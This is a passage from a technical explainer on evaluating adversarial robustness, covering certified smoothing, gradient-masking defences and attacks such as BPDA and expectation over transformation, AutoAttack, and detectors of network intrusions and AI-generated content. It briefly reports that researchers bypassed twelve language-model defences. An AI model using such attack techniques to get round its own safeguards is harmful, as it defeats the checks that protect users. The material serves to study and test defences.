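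| Randomised smoothing | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Wrong for at most 0.1% of inputs, on average | Best possible from the vote share alone |

Diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 54.3% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The smoothed system used a pretrained classifier and a diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the certification method. It still shows how much certified accuracy a developer currently gives up for a certificate that is deterministic and quick to compute.

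Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering that chance would take far more computation. The 2022 survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* instead recommends smoothed models for safety-critical systems such as neural-network controllers.

The error allowance seems a weak reason to reject smoothing. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the allowance from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of votes would restore it. The number of runs needed for any certificate is a much bigger obstacle. A fraud scorer that must answer within a fraction of a second can't run a large network 100,000 times for each payment, although it might manage a few thousand runs of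 a small network.

### What the radius covers

An ℓ2 radius covers a much smaller ℓ∞ budget. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing each by $\epsilon$ is an ℓ2 change of $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\epsilon$. A radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of about 2.3/255, and the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues' best classifiers certified about 25% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, while the best adversarially trained network keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

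That comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because a ball of radius 1.74 also contains changes that the ℓ∞ budget excludes, such as moving one colour value from zero to its maximum. But the conversion gets worse as the budget grows. According to *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), smoothing certifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 at 16/255, no better than guessing among ten classes. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.33/255, and covering 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1.

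Other kinds of noise can certify robustness to other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that also applies to discrete data, with the developer choosing the noise and a matching measure of distance. For text, the distance might be the number of replaced words. A certificate for three replaced words would not cover a scammer rewriting the whole message.

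Certificates for fraud detection have the same problem. A ball around a payment contains vectors that break the domain constraints and leaves out many things a fraudster could do, such as splitting the payment in two or talking a call-centre worker into approving it. If the bank adds a new payment channel, its old certificates still hold for the old inputs but don't cover fraud through the new channel.

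A certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable, so a wrong decision can be certified. Suppose the thief moves the fraud from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9), an ℓ2 change of about 0.57, which is well outside the certified radius of 0.358. The linear scorer now gives −0.4 and accepts the payment. The bank can issue a valid certificate for this decision too, with a radius of about 0.18, even though the payment is still fraudulent.

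## Measuring robustness by attacking the finished system

Most systems in use have no certificate, so developers measure their robustness by attacking them. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight that bound is depends on the strongest attack the tester tried.

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the same 100 images with the same budget (the counts are invented). The classifier labels 70 images correctly under attack A, 64 under attack B and 66 under attack C. Reporting 64%, the result of the strongest attack, would still be too generous, because the attacks succeed on different images:

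| Attacks that cause an error | Images |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 24 |
| A and B only | 3 |
| A and C only | 2 |
| B and C only | 5 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 4 |
| C only | 3 |
| None | 58 |

A real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Only 58 images survive all three, so robust accuracy is at most 58%. In symbols, with $a$ ranging over the attacks,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_a \mathbf{1}[C(a(x_i)) = y_i] \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

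The left side is 58% here and the right side is 64%. Adding a fourth attack could lower the left side but never raise it. If a combined attack appears weaker than one of its parts, the test is probably flawed.

The true figure could still be far below 58%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

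### Defences that only hide the gradient

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail when the gradient is useless, even if harmful inputs are easy to find. Suppose the bank rounds both fields of a payment to one decimal place before applying the linear scorer, $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$. A tiny change to the payment usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the tester will almost always conclude that the fraud at (0.9, 0.5) can't evade detection. But the thief can still submit (0.6, 0.8), which rounding doesn't change and which scores −0.1.

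Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and identify three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, or from numerical errors, that make the gradient missing or wrong.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which makes the gradient different on every run.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as running a generative model many times before classifying.

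For shattered gradients, they developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally to get the classifier's output, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a preprocessing step $g$ changes its input only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

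For the rounded payment, this restores the gradient (2, −1), and PGD soon finds (0.6, 0.8). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation to compute the classifier's output as well made the attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes search over a different variable. If the preprocessing leaves every image $h(z)$ unchanged, the attacker can adjust $z$ without differentiating through the preprocessing.

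### What happened to nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine methods from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All the papers argued for robustness against white-box attackers, without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
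|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar changes | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Adversarial training with this encoding gave 30% accuracy under attack, lower than the 47% that PGD training achieved without it, although the combination had looked like a large advance. The network had trained on a weak attack that couldn't handle the encoding properly, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

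The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the robustness claimed for either, though the claim for one was only about 16% accuracy under attack at half the usual perturbation budget.

They also list signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
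- random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the attack success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.

The last sign is the easiest to check. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so any accuracy that remains must come from the attack's poor search, not from robustness.

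Thermometer encoding had already shown the second sign. Its designers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while attack images transferred from another network lowered it to 67%. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 67%, and the white-box attack needed improvement. Even a defence that passes all five checks can fail against a better attack.

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence may add noise, resize the image or switch off parts of the network at random. An attack computed for one random draw may fail on the next, which makes the defence look robust. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over $k$ random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at every step of the attack:

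$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.25, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign about 60% of the time, while the average of 20 gradients has the right sign about 87% of the time.

The designers of random resizing and padding had tested attacks on a small set of resizing patterns and dismissed a larger search as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made it practical by averaging over randomly sampled patterns. They reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

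Researchers still make this mistake. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on the features of a frozen diffusion model, which receives a noisy copy of each image. They reported substantial robustness without any adversarial training. Their results on CIFAR-10 include these three classifiers, which differ in the layer that supplies the features or the amount of noise:

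| Layer and noise step | Clean accuracy | Under APGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, step 50 | 81% | 33.4% | 46% |
| Layer 8, step 90 | 73% | 44.4% | 56% |
| Layer 7, step 90 | 71% | 41.1% | 53% |

APGD is an improved version of PGD and one of the attacks in AutoAttack. With the same images, budget and settings, accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher than under APGD, but it was about 12 points higher for all three classifiers. The difference may come from fresh noise in each run or from different test images. Either way, the higher figures aren't sound evidence of robustness.

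The first of these is the classifier whose robust accuracy fell to 17.3% when Huang and colleagues averaged the gradients. In a separate test, they fixed the noise so that randomness could not interfere with the attack. The diffusion features resisted small changes better than an ordinary network did, but they still needed adversarial training to be competitive. The original idea was partly right, but the original measurement greatly overestimated its robustness.

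Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested their network more carefully. It contains units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They reported 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a version of AutoAttack for randomised models that averages 20 gradients at each step. They also used black-box attacks, transferred attacks and longer runs of PGD to check for gradient masking.

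Habibi and colleagues compare the result with other randomised defences, including DiffPure at 71.3%. It is also higher than the 73.7% record for deterministic networks, but they rightly don't treat the two as directly comparable. A tester could learn more by averaging more gradients until the accuracy stops falling, or by fixing the starting states and running the standard AutoAttack.

### Purification by generative models

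DiffPure is a purification defence. It tries to remove the attacker's changes by passing each input through a generative model before classification. The classifier needs no retraining, but the generative model can cause obfuscated gradients.

PixelDefend, one of the defenses in the 2018 tests, searches within the budget for the image to which a generative model assigns the highest probability. Its designers thought the long calculation and vanishing gradients would make an attack on the whole system impractical. BPDA avoided that calculation and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

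Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce images that looked almost like the originals but fooled the classifier. If the search always found the closest image, Defense-GAN would leave those images unchanged and have 0% robust accuracy. The real search is imperfect and often disturbs the attack, so their best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore comes from errors in the search, not from the principle behind the defence.

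Newer purifiers use diffusion models. They add noise to the image to dilute the attack, then remove the noise step by step and pass the result to the classifier. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image's detail. The method resembles denoised smoothing, but without the vote and proof that produce a certificate.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses more noise than earlier purifiers and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the original. It reports 44.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 2 points above the previous best purifier. Purification takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the previous best. Because the denoising process is short, testers can calculate gradients through the whole defence instead of approximating them.

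Nguyen and colleagues describe the 44.2% as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained networks of Huang and colleagues reach up to 56.4% on ImageNet at the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, yet they suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks. If that is mainly how the noise helps, a better gradient estimate could remove much of the benefit. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks exploited purifiers' dependence on randomness.

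### AutoAttack's four attacks

Testers can easily weaken an attack by choosing a poor step size or too few steps. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to remove most of these choices. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every dataset, model and norm, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

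The first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls, it shortens them and returns to the best point found so far. This avoids the errors that a badly chosen fixed step can cause.

The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy can fail when a network's raw outputs, or logits, are very large. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 2 and 1. Multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it makes the probability of the correct class round to 1, so the gradient practically vanishes. The DLR loss is

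$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75 before and after the multiplication, so a network can't weaken this attack just by scaling up its outputs.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a budget, so it can succeed on images where the other searches get stuck. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the classifier's output scores, so missing or misleading gradients don't affect it.

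Croce and Hein found that some of the four attacks failed badly against certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Even when two attacks had similar success rates, they often succeeded on different images, as in the example with 58 survivors.

Zhang and colleagues used PGD to measure a robust accuracy of 56.6% for their released TRADES model on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 53.1%, the figure on the RobustBench leaderboard, so the PGD test had overstated the model's robustness by at least 3.5 points. An error of that size matters when researchers compare two training methods that differ by a point or two, but it is much smaller than PixelDefend's fall from 46% to 9%.

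### What RobustBench accepts

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced the leaderboard that researchers now use most often to compare robust image classifiers. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" accuracy, the lowest accuracy under any accepted attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which combines AutoAttack's components automatically instead of by hand, reported more than 120 defences on the leaderboard.

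The second column is necessary because a model can do unusually well against AutoAttack without being more robust. MeanSparse's apparent CIFAR-10 record, for example, disappeared under a stronger attack. When a test is fixed, developers can also choose designs that suit it, perhaps unintentionally.

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying an input. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes more care and computation. The rule excludes diffusion purification and randomised smoothing, although researchers can prove smoothing's robustness in other ways. The most competitive models on the leaderboard therefore rely on adversarial training. The standard test can't establish how strong the excluded defences are, so their absence doesn't mean that they are weak.

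### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack takes account of everything the tester knows about a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues say the tester should design it after the defence is complete, and again whenever the developer changes the defence. They compare the final attack to a test set, because its result loses much of its value once the developer has used it to improve the defence.

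Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences published at leading conferences, even though all 13 papers had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. The researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is therefore a useful minimum test, but it cannot replace studying the defence.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which trains a neural network to produce the attacks used in adversarial training, is an early example of a paper that fills in the checklist from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its tests include the learned attacker, a gradient attack like PGD, attacks transferred from another model and a random search. They follow the checklist's rule against testing only with attacks used in training. But the paper counts a general-purpose attack by Carlini and Wagner as adaptive, although it wasn't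 tailored to the defence, so a completed checklist doesn't guarantee that the attacks are strong.

The same problem affects defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### When an attack cannot be run

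In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) studied detectors that treat a computer network as a graph, with computers as nodes and connections as edges. Their attack adds harmless-looking connections so that a malicious one no longer stands out. The attack's budget is the number of connections it may add.

Choosing those connections requires gradients through the detector's scoring, which could be computed for only three of the five detectors. Zhao and Hassan report no success rate for the other two and stress that the missing result is not evidence of robustness. An attacker might still train a substitute model or use a black-box search. Zhao and Hassan also report no success rate for their own simple detector, which this attack can't target either.

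Three detectors and four datasets gave 12 combinations. In four of them, the detector flagged no malicious connections even before the attack, so there was nothing to evade. Recording those cases as "0% attack success" would make the worst detectors look the most robust. These are the results for seven of the other eight:

| Detector | Dataset | Malicious connections flagged | Added connections needed to hide all of them |
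|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | LANL | 352 | 2 |
| VGRNN | LANL | 371 | 2 |
| VGRNN | CI-2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Euler | LANL | 407 | 5 |
| Euler | OpTC | 1,059 | 10 |
| Argus | OpTC | 1,053 | 20 |
| Argus | CI-2017 | 145 | None hidden, even with 50 |

In the eighth case, VGRNN on OpTC, the attack hid 12.5% of the flagged connections with a budget of 2 and 93.8% with a budget of 50. The detector would have looked fairly robust if it had been tested with only the smallest budget.

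The third row is based on only three connections out of 119, so its 100% success rate is better evidence of the detector's poor coverage than of the attack's strength. In the last row, the success rate stays at zero as the budget grows. Zhao and Hassan may be right that the detector resists the attack, but this pattern is also a warning sign of a failing attack. A second attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish the two explanations.

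The small budgets assume an attacker with full access to the detector. Most intruders would need more effort to find the right connections, so Zhao and Hassan present the results as showing how easy evasion could be in the best case for the attacker.

### What a robustness report must state

A report has to contain enough detail for another researcher to check its claim and try to disprove it. It should begin with a precise threat model, because a claim like "robust to manipulation" is too vague to test. An example of a testable claim is "90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access".

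An evaluation should also report clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several budgets. The best CIFAR-10 model trained by Huang and colleagues has 95.1% clean accuracy, 91.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 72.0% at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input, because if accuracy levels off before then, the attack is usually failing. For attacks with no fixed budget, they recommend reporting the size of the change to the input instead of the success rate.

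The ranking of two models can change with the norm used to limit the attack. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a redesigned WideResNet scores higher than the standard version at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (71.07% against 70.69%) but lower at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (68.71% against 69.78%).

An evaluation should specify the attacker's knowledge just as precisely, because "white-box" can leave doubt about whether the attacker knows the training data, the preprocessing or the random choices made at test time. Athalye and colleagues suggest listing each thing the attacker knows. For a randomised defence, they assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values drawn in a particular run.

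Effort includes all the attack settings, such as the number of steps, restarts, queries and averaged gradients. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computation, because a defence that makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. A limit on queries can be realistic for a fraud scorer, but a bank that relies on such a limit should state it in the threat model and test what happens if the thief gets more attempts.

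Finally, the report should show that the attacks have converged. The tester can double the number of steps, restarts or averaged gradients and check that the accuracy barely changes. But an attack can converge while optimising the wrong objective, as happened when Yin and colleagues tested their integrated detection system. The report should therefore also explain why the attack's loss suits the defence and include at least one attack that works differently.

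For the fraud scorer, a complete claim might read: "The scorer blocks 58 of 100 past frauds when an attacker who knows its weights can change the scaled amount and time fields by up to 0.3. We ran PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts, and a black-box search with 5,000 queries, and counted a fraud as blocked only if neither attack got it past the scorer. Doubling the steps and queries changed no decisions."

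## What detection rates on synthetic attacks do and do not show

Detectors for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a server with traffic from many machines, often score about 99% on public datasets. In *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) point out that these attacks are still very effective in practice, and they think current models mostly overfit the datasets. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since a company may detect a flood and still be unable to stop it. But a detection rate can be correct for the test and still mislead the people who rely on it, especially when an algorithm made the test attacks.

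### One generator for training and testing

Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, had very few examples of three kinds of network attack. They trained a GAN on each kind and added some of the generated samples to the training data. To measure robustness, they replaced the real attacks in the test set with other generated samples.

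Their measure is the relative drop in F1:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{F1_{\text{real}} - F1_{\text{generated}}}{F1_{\text{real}}}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the attacks the model assigns to the right class, $FN$ counts the attacks it misses, and $FP$ counts the other traffic it wrongly puts in that class. TabTransformer is a transformer for tabular data, and the MLP is a plain neural network.

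| Model | Added to the training data | Botnet | Web attacks | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GAN samples for all three | −24.75% | −3.80% | −9.80% |
| | GAN samples for two, noisy copies for infiltration | −24.97% | −0.87% | 100% |
| MLP | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | GAN samples for all three | −39.57% | −10.84% | −337.50% |

A negative drop means that the generated attacks were easier to recognise than the real ones. Basuki and Kurniasih interpret the negative drops as improved resilience, but a real attacker can always submit the original input unchanged, so a model's worst case can't be better than its result on the original inputs.

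The published precision and recall allow a rough reconstruction of what happened, assuming the test swapped in equal numbers of generated attacks and left the false alarms unchanged. The TabTransformer's three negative drops in the second row are then consistent with it recognising every generated attack, though it had recognised only 72% of the real botnet traffic and six of the seven real infiltrations. The most impressive figure in the table, −337.50%, is consistent with an MLP that found all seven generated infiltrations but only one of the seven real ones, which would raise its F1 from 0.20 to 0.875. That MLP probably found fewer real infiltrations than any other augmented model.

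Both the MLP and the TabTransformer seem to have recognised all the generated attacks, and the TabTransformer's score rose less because it had started higher. The counts therefore don't support the distinction Basuki and Kurniasih draw between the models. They suspect the MLP of memorising the generator's output, and regard the TabTransformer's smaller negative drops (rises in score) as a better sign of real robustness.

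The test attacks were so easy to detect because Basuki and Kurniasih generated them with GANs trained without the intrusion detector, so nothing in the process searched for the detector's mistakes. They trained each GAN on a single attack class, so its discriminator learned to separate real samples of that class from generated ones. It did not learn the boundary between harmless and malicious traffic, though they describe the samples as lying near that boundary.

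The 100% drops are also doubtful. The GAN for infiltration had only 29 training examples, and Basuki and Kurniasih rated its output as bad because it was so far from the real data. A model that doesn't classify those samples as infiltration may therefore be correct.

The third row of the table is close to a test with a held-out generator, one that produced none of the training data. For infiltration, the model in that row was trained on real examples with random noise added, not on GAN samples. It classified none of the GAN's infiltrations correctly, though it did well on the other two classes.

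Image researchers noticed a similar effect years earlier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks trained and tested on attacks made with the fast gradient sign method could be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The method uses the true label to compute its changes to an image, and these are simple enough that a network can learn to predict the label from them. The paper calls this label leaking and recommends computing the attack from the network's predicted label instead. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) still finds the effect when the attack doesn't use true labels, and concludes that it can always occur in networks trained on one-step attacks.

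Accuracy can fall under attack even when labels leak. In the 2016 paper, an adversarially trained network leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, but the attack caused so many other errors that accuracy still fell. Checking whether accuracy rises under attack is therefore quick but will miss milder cases.

A better check is to test with attacks from another source. Basuki and Kurniasih themselves recommend an independent generator or a standard attack such as PGD. One held-out generator may not be enough, because retrained random forests detected anywhere from under 1% to 100% of attacks, depending on which malware GAN generated them.

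### Detecting the generator instead of the attack

Basuki and Kurniasih also added noise to harmless traffic, at the same strength as in the noisy copies of infiltration traffic. The model trained on those copies raised false alarms on 9.28% of this harmless traffic, compared with 2.19% for the model trained only on GAN samples. They explain that the first model had learned to associate the noise with infiltration.

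Any generator can leave traces in its output that real attacks lack. Suppose a bank's generator writes amounts such as 41.2837, while genuine payments have two decimal places. A detector that looks only for extra decimals can catch 100% of the generated frauds, but it will miss every fraud that a person types in.

The control is to pass harmless inputs through the generator without turning them into attacks, and count how many the detector flags. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, did this for inpainting, where a diffusion model replaces part of a photograph. Most such models first compress the whole picture with an autoencoder, edit the compressed version and then decompress it. This slightly changes every pixel, including those outside the edited region. Here is how often one detector flagged each kind of picture:

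| Picture | Generated content | Background through the autoencoder | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph, compressed and decompressed | No | Yes | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | Yes | No | 11% |

The detector responds almost entirely to the autoencoder. Two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, also depended on the background. They detected 83% and 86% of images with ordinary inpainting, but 10% and 12% after Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels around the edit.

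The edited region is identical in both versions, so the difficulty of finding small edits does not explain the difference in detection. Pasting generated content into an untouched photograph might create a hybrid that no detector has trained on, so Nebioglu and colleagues also tested an inpainting method that works directly on pixels and leaves the background alone. The detector flagged only 10% of the pictures this method produced. Several popular editing tools also offer background restoration as an ordinary option, so a forger could evade detection without meaning to.

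The autoencoder's trace is useful evidence that a certain type of software has processed a picture. Selling the detector as a test for forged content is a problem, because it can flag an unedited photograph and miss a forged one.

Training on pictures with restored backgrounds helped only partly. The best detector reached 75.3% accuracy on them, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on an even mixture of these and ordinary inpainted pictures kept 88.8% accuracy on the ordinary ones, but reached only 58.6% on pictures from an inpainting model it hadn't trained on.

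A bank can run the same control by passing genuine payments through its generator's scaling and rounding steps. For text, it can ask the language model that wrote the scam messages to rewrite honest ones. Sharma and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their safeguard classifiers because a language model wrote both the harmful and the harmless examples, which made its style less useful for telling them apart.

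### Held-out generators and held-out genuine inputs

The largest tests with held-out generators evaluate detectors of AI-generated images and text. Generated content need not be an attack, but these detectors have the same problem when someone uses a new generator.

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected images from 26 recent generators and ran 15 published detectors on them. Most had an accuracy near 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the new images and tested them on the rest and on two outside datasets. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. MAFDNet is the researchers' own detector.

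| Detector | AIGI-26 | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, as published | 0.1% / 0.7% | | |
| AIDE, retrained | 88.2% / 13.9% | 83.9% / 79.3% | 92.5% / 64.3% |
| LTD, retrained | 97.8% / 23.6% | 94.0% / 90.1% | 96.3% / 63.7% |
| MAFDNet | 87.3% / 10.3% | 65.3% / 25.7% | 84.0% / 47.4% |

AIDE's rise from 0.1% to 88.2% shows how much detection depends on training with the same generators. On DailyBench, one of the outside datasets, AIDE and LTD still catch most of the generated images, but they also flag 79% and 90% of the real ones. They seem to have learned what real photographs look like in one collection and to treat unfamiliar photographs as fake. A test that combined new generators with the old real photographs might not have revealed this problem.

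Part of such a loss may come from the threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) recalibrated a detector called Effort and raised its mean accuracy across test sets from 79.4% to 89.5%. But a new threshold wouldn't have made most of the published detectors in the AIGI-26 test accurate, because their scores barely separated real images from generated ones. Their average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was at most 59.2%, where guessing would give about 50%.

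How different the held-out generator is also matters. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), an existing detector called B-Free has 98.9% accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3 and almost the same on versions 1.4 and 2, but 78.2% on version 3 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5. Testing only on versions 1.3, 1.4 and 2 would not have revealed these drops.

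Text detectors show the same pattern. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.97 on its own benchmark but did much worse on other collections and on text from newer language models. The human texts in that benchmark are largely fiction, while those in their second benchmark come from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The features that mattered most for detection also differed between the two benchmarks. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that such detectors often learn the style of a dataset rather than signs of machine authorship.

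Some detectors do recognise text from a generator left out of their training data. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a Russian text detector on a held-out OpenAI model, and the detector caught 95% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The detector had more trouble with unfamiliar genres of human writing. When the researchers held out a genre instead of a generator, it wrongly flagged 31% of human-written search-engine marketing copy and 4% of human-written news.

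### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Many test sets contain equal numbers of attacks and genuine inputs. On such a set, if a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, 99% of its alarms are correct. That percentage would be lower in a system where attacks are rare.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000,000 decisions, and 1,000 of them involve crafted inputs. The detector flags 990 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine payments, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms are correct, or about 9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of correct alarms is

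$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Lowering the false positive rate has a much larger effect than raising the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 0 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 999 | 49.8% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Compared with the first row, the detector in the last row misses 190 more attacks but raises about 9,000 fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Raising 9,990 false alarms may be acceptable if each one only triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if each one freezes a customer's card. AIDE, with its retrained detection rate of 88.2% and false positive rate of 13.9%, would raise nearly 139,000 false alarms in the same million decisions, and fewer than 1% of its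 alarms would be correct.

Teachers who use text detectors have the same problem. Turnitin, which sells them, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents. Pudasaini and colleagues point out that even this rate can lead to many wrongful accusations across millions of submissions.

Accuracy, precision or F1 on a balanced test set can mislead when a report doesn't say how common attacks are in real use. A developer can estimate how many alarms are false by running the detector silently on live traffic for a week, counting the alarms, and having people review a random sample of them.

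### Few test attacks and many attempts

A detector that misses none of 300 test attacks may still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.01, so a tester can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the detector catches all $n$ attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is roughly $3/n$.

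That bound applies only to the generator that produced the 300 attacks. Attacks from another generator could succeed 50% of the time, and the test would not show it.

The attacks may not be independent either. If a language model wrote 30 versions of each of ten scam messages, and all versions of a message tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten attacks than to 300. Detecting all ten would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* gives a 95% interval of 22% to 40% for its false positive rate on marketing copy. Treating the 623 human texts as independent would give about 27% to 35%, so the wider interval probably accounts for similarities between texts.

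Small samples make many of the figures in this field uncertain. Finding six of seven real infiltrations is a detection rate of 86%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to almost 100%. The Russian detector's 1% false positive rate on the OpenAI test is about four of 392 human texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written Kazakh, warns that its detection rates for individual generators are coarse. It had 85 test passages from one language model and 75 from another. With 75 passages, the measured rate could easily be 3 or 4 points above or below a true detection rate of 90%.

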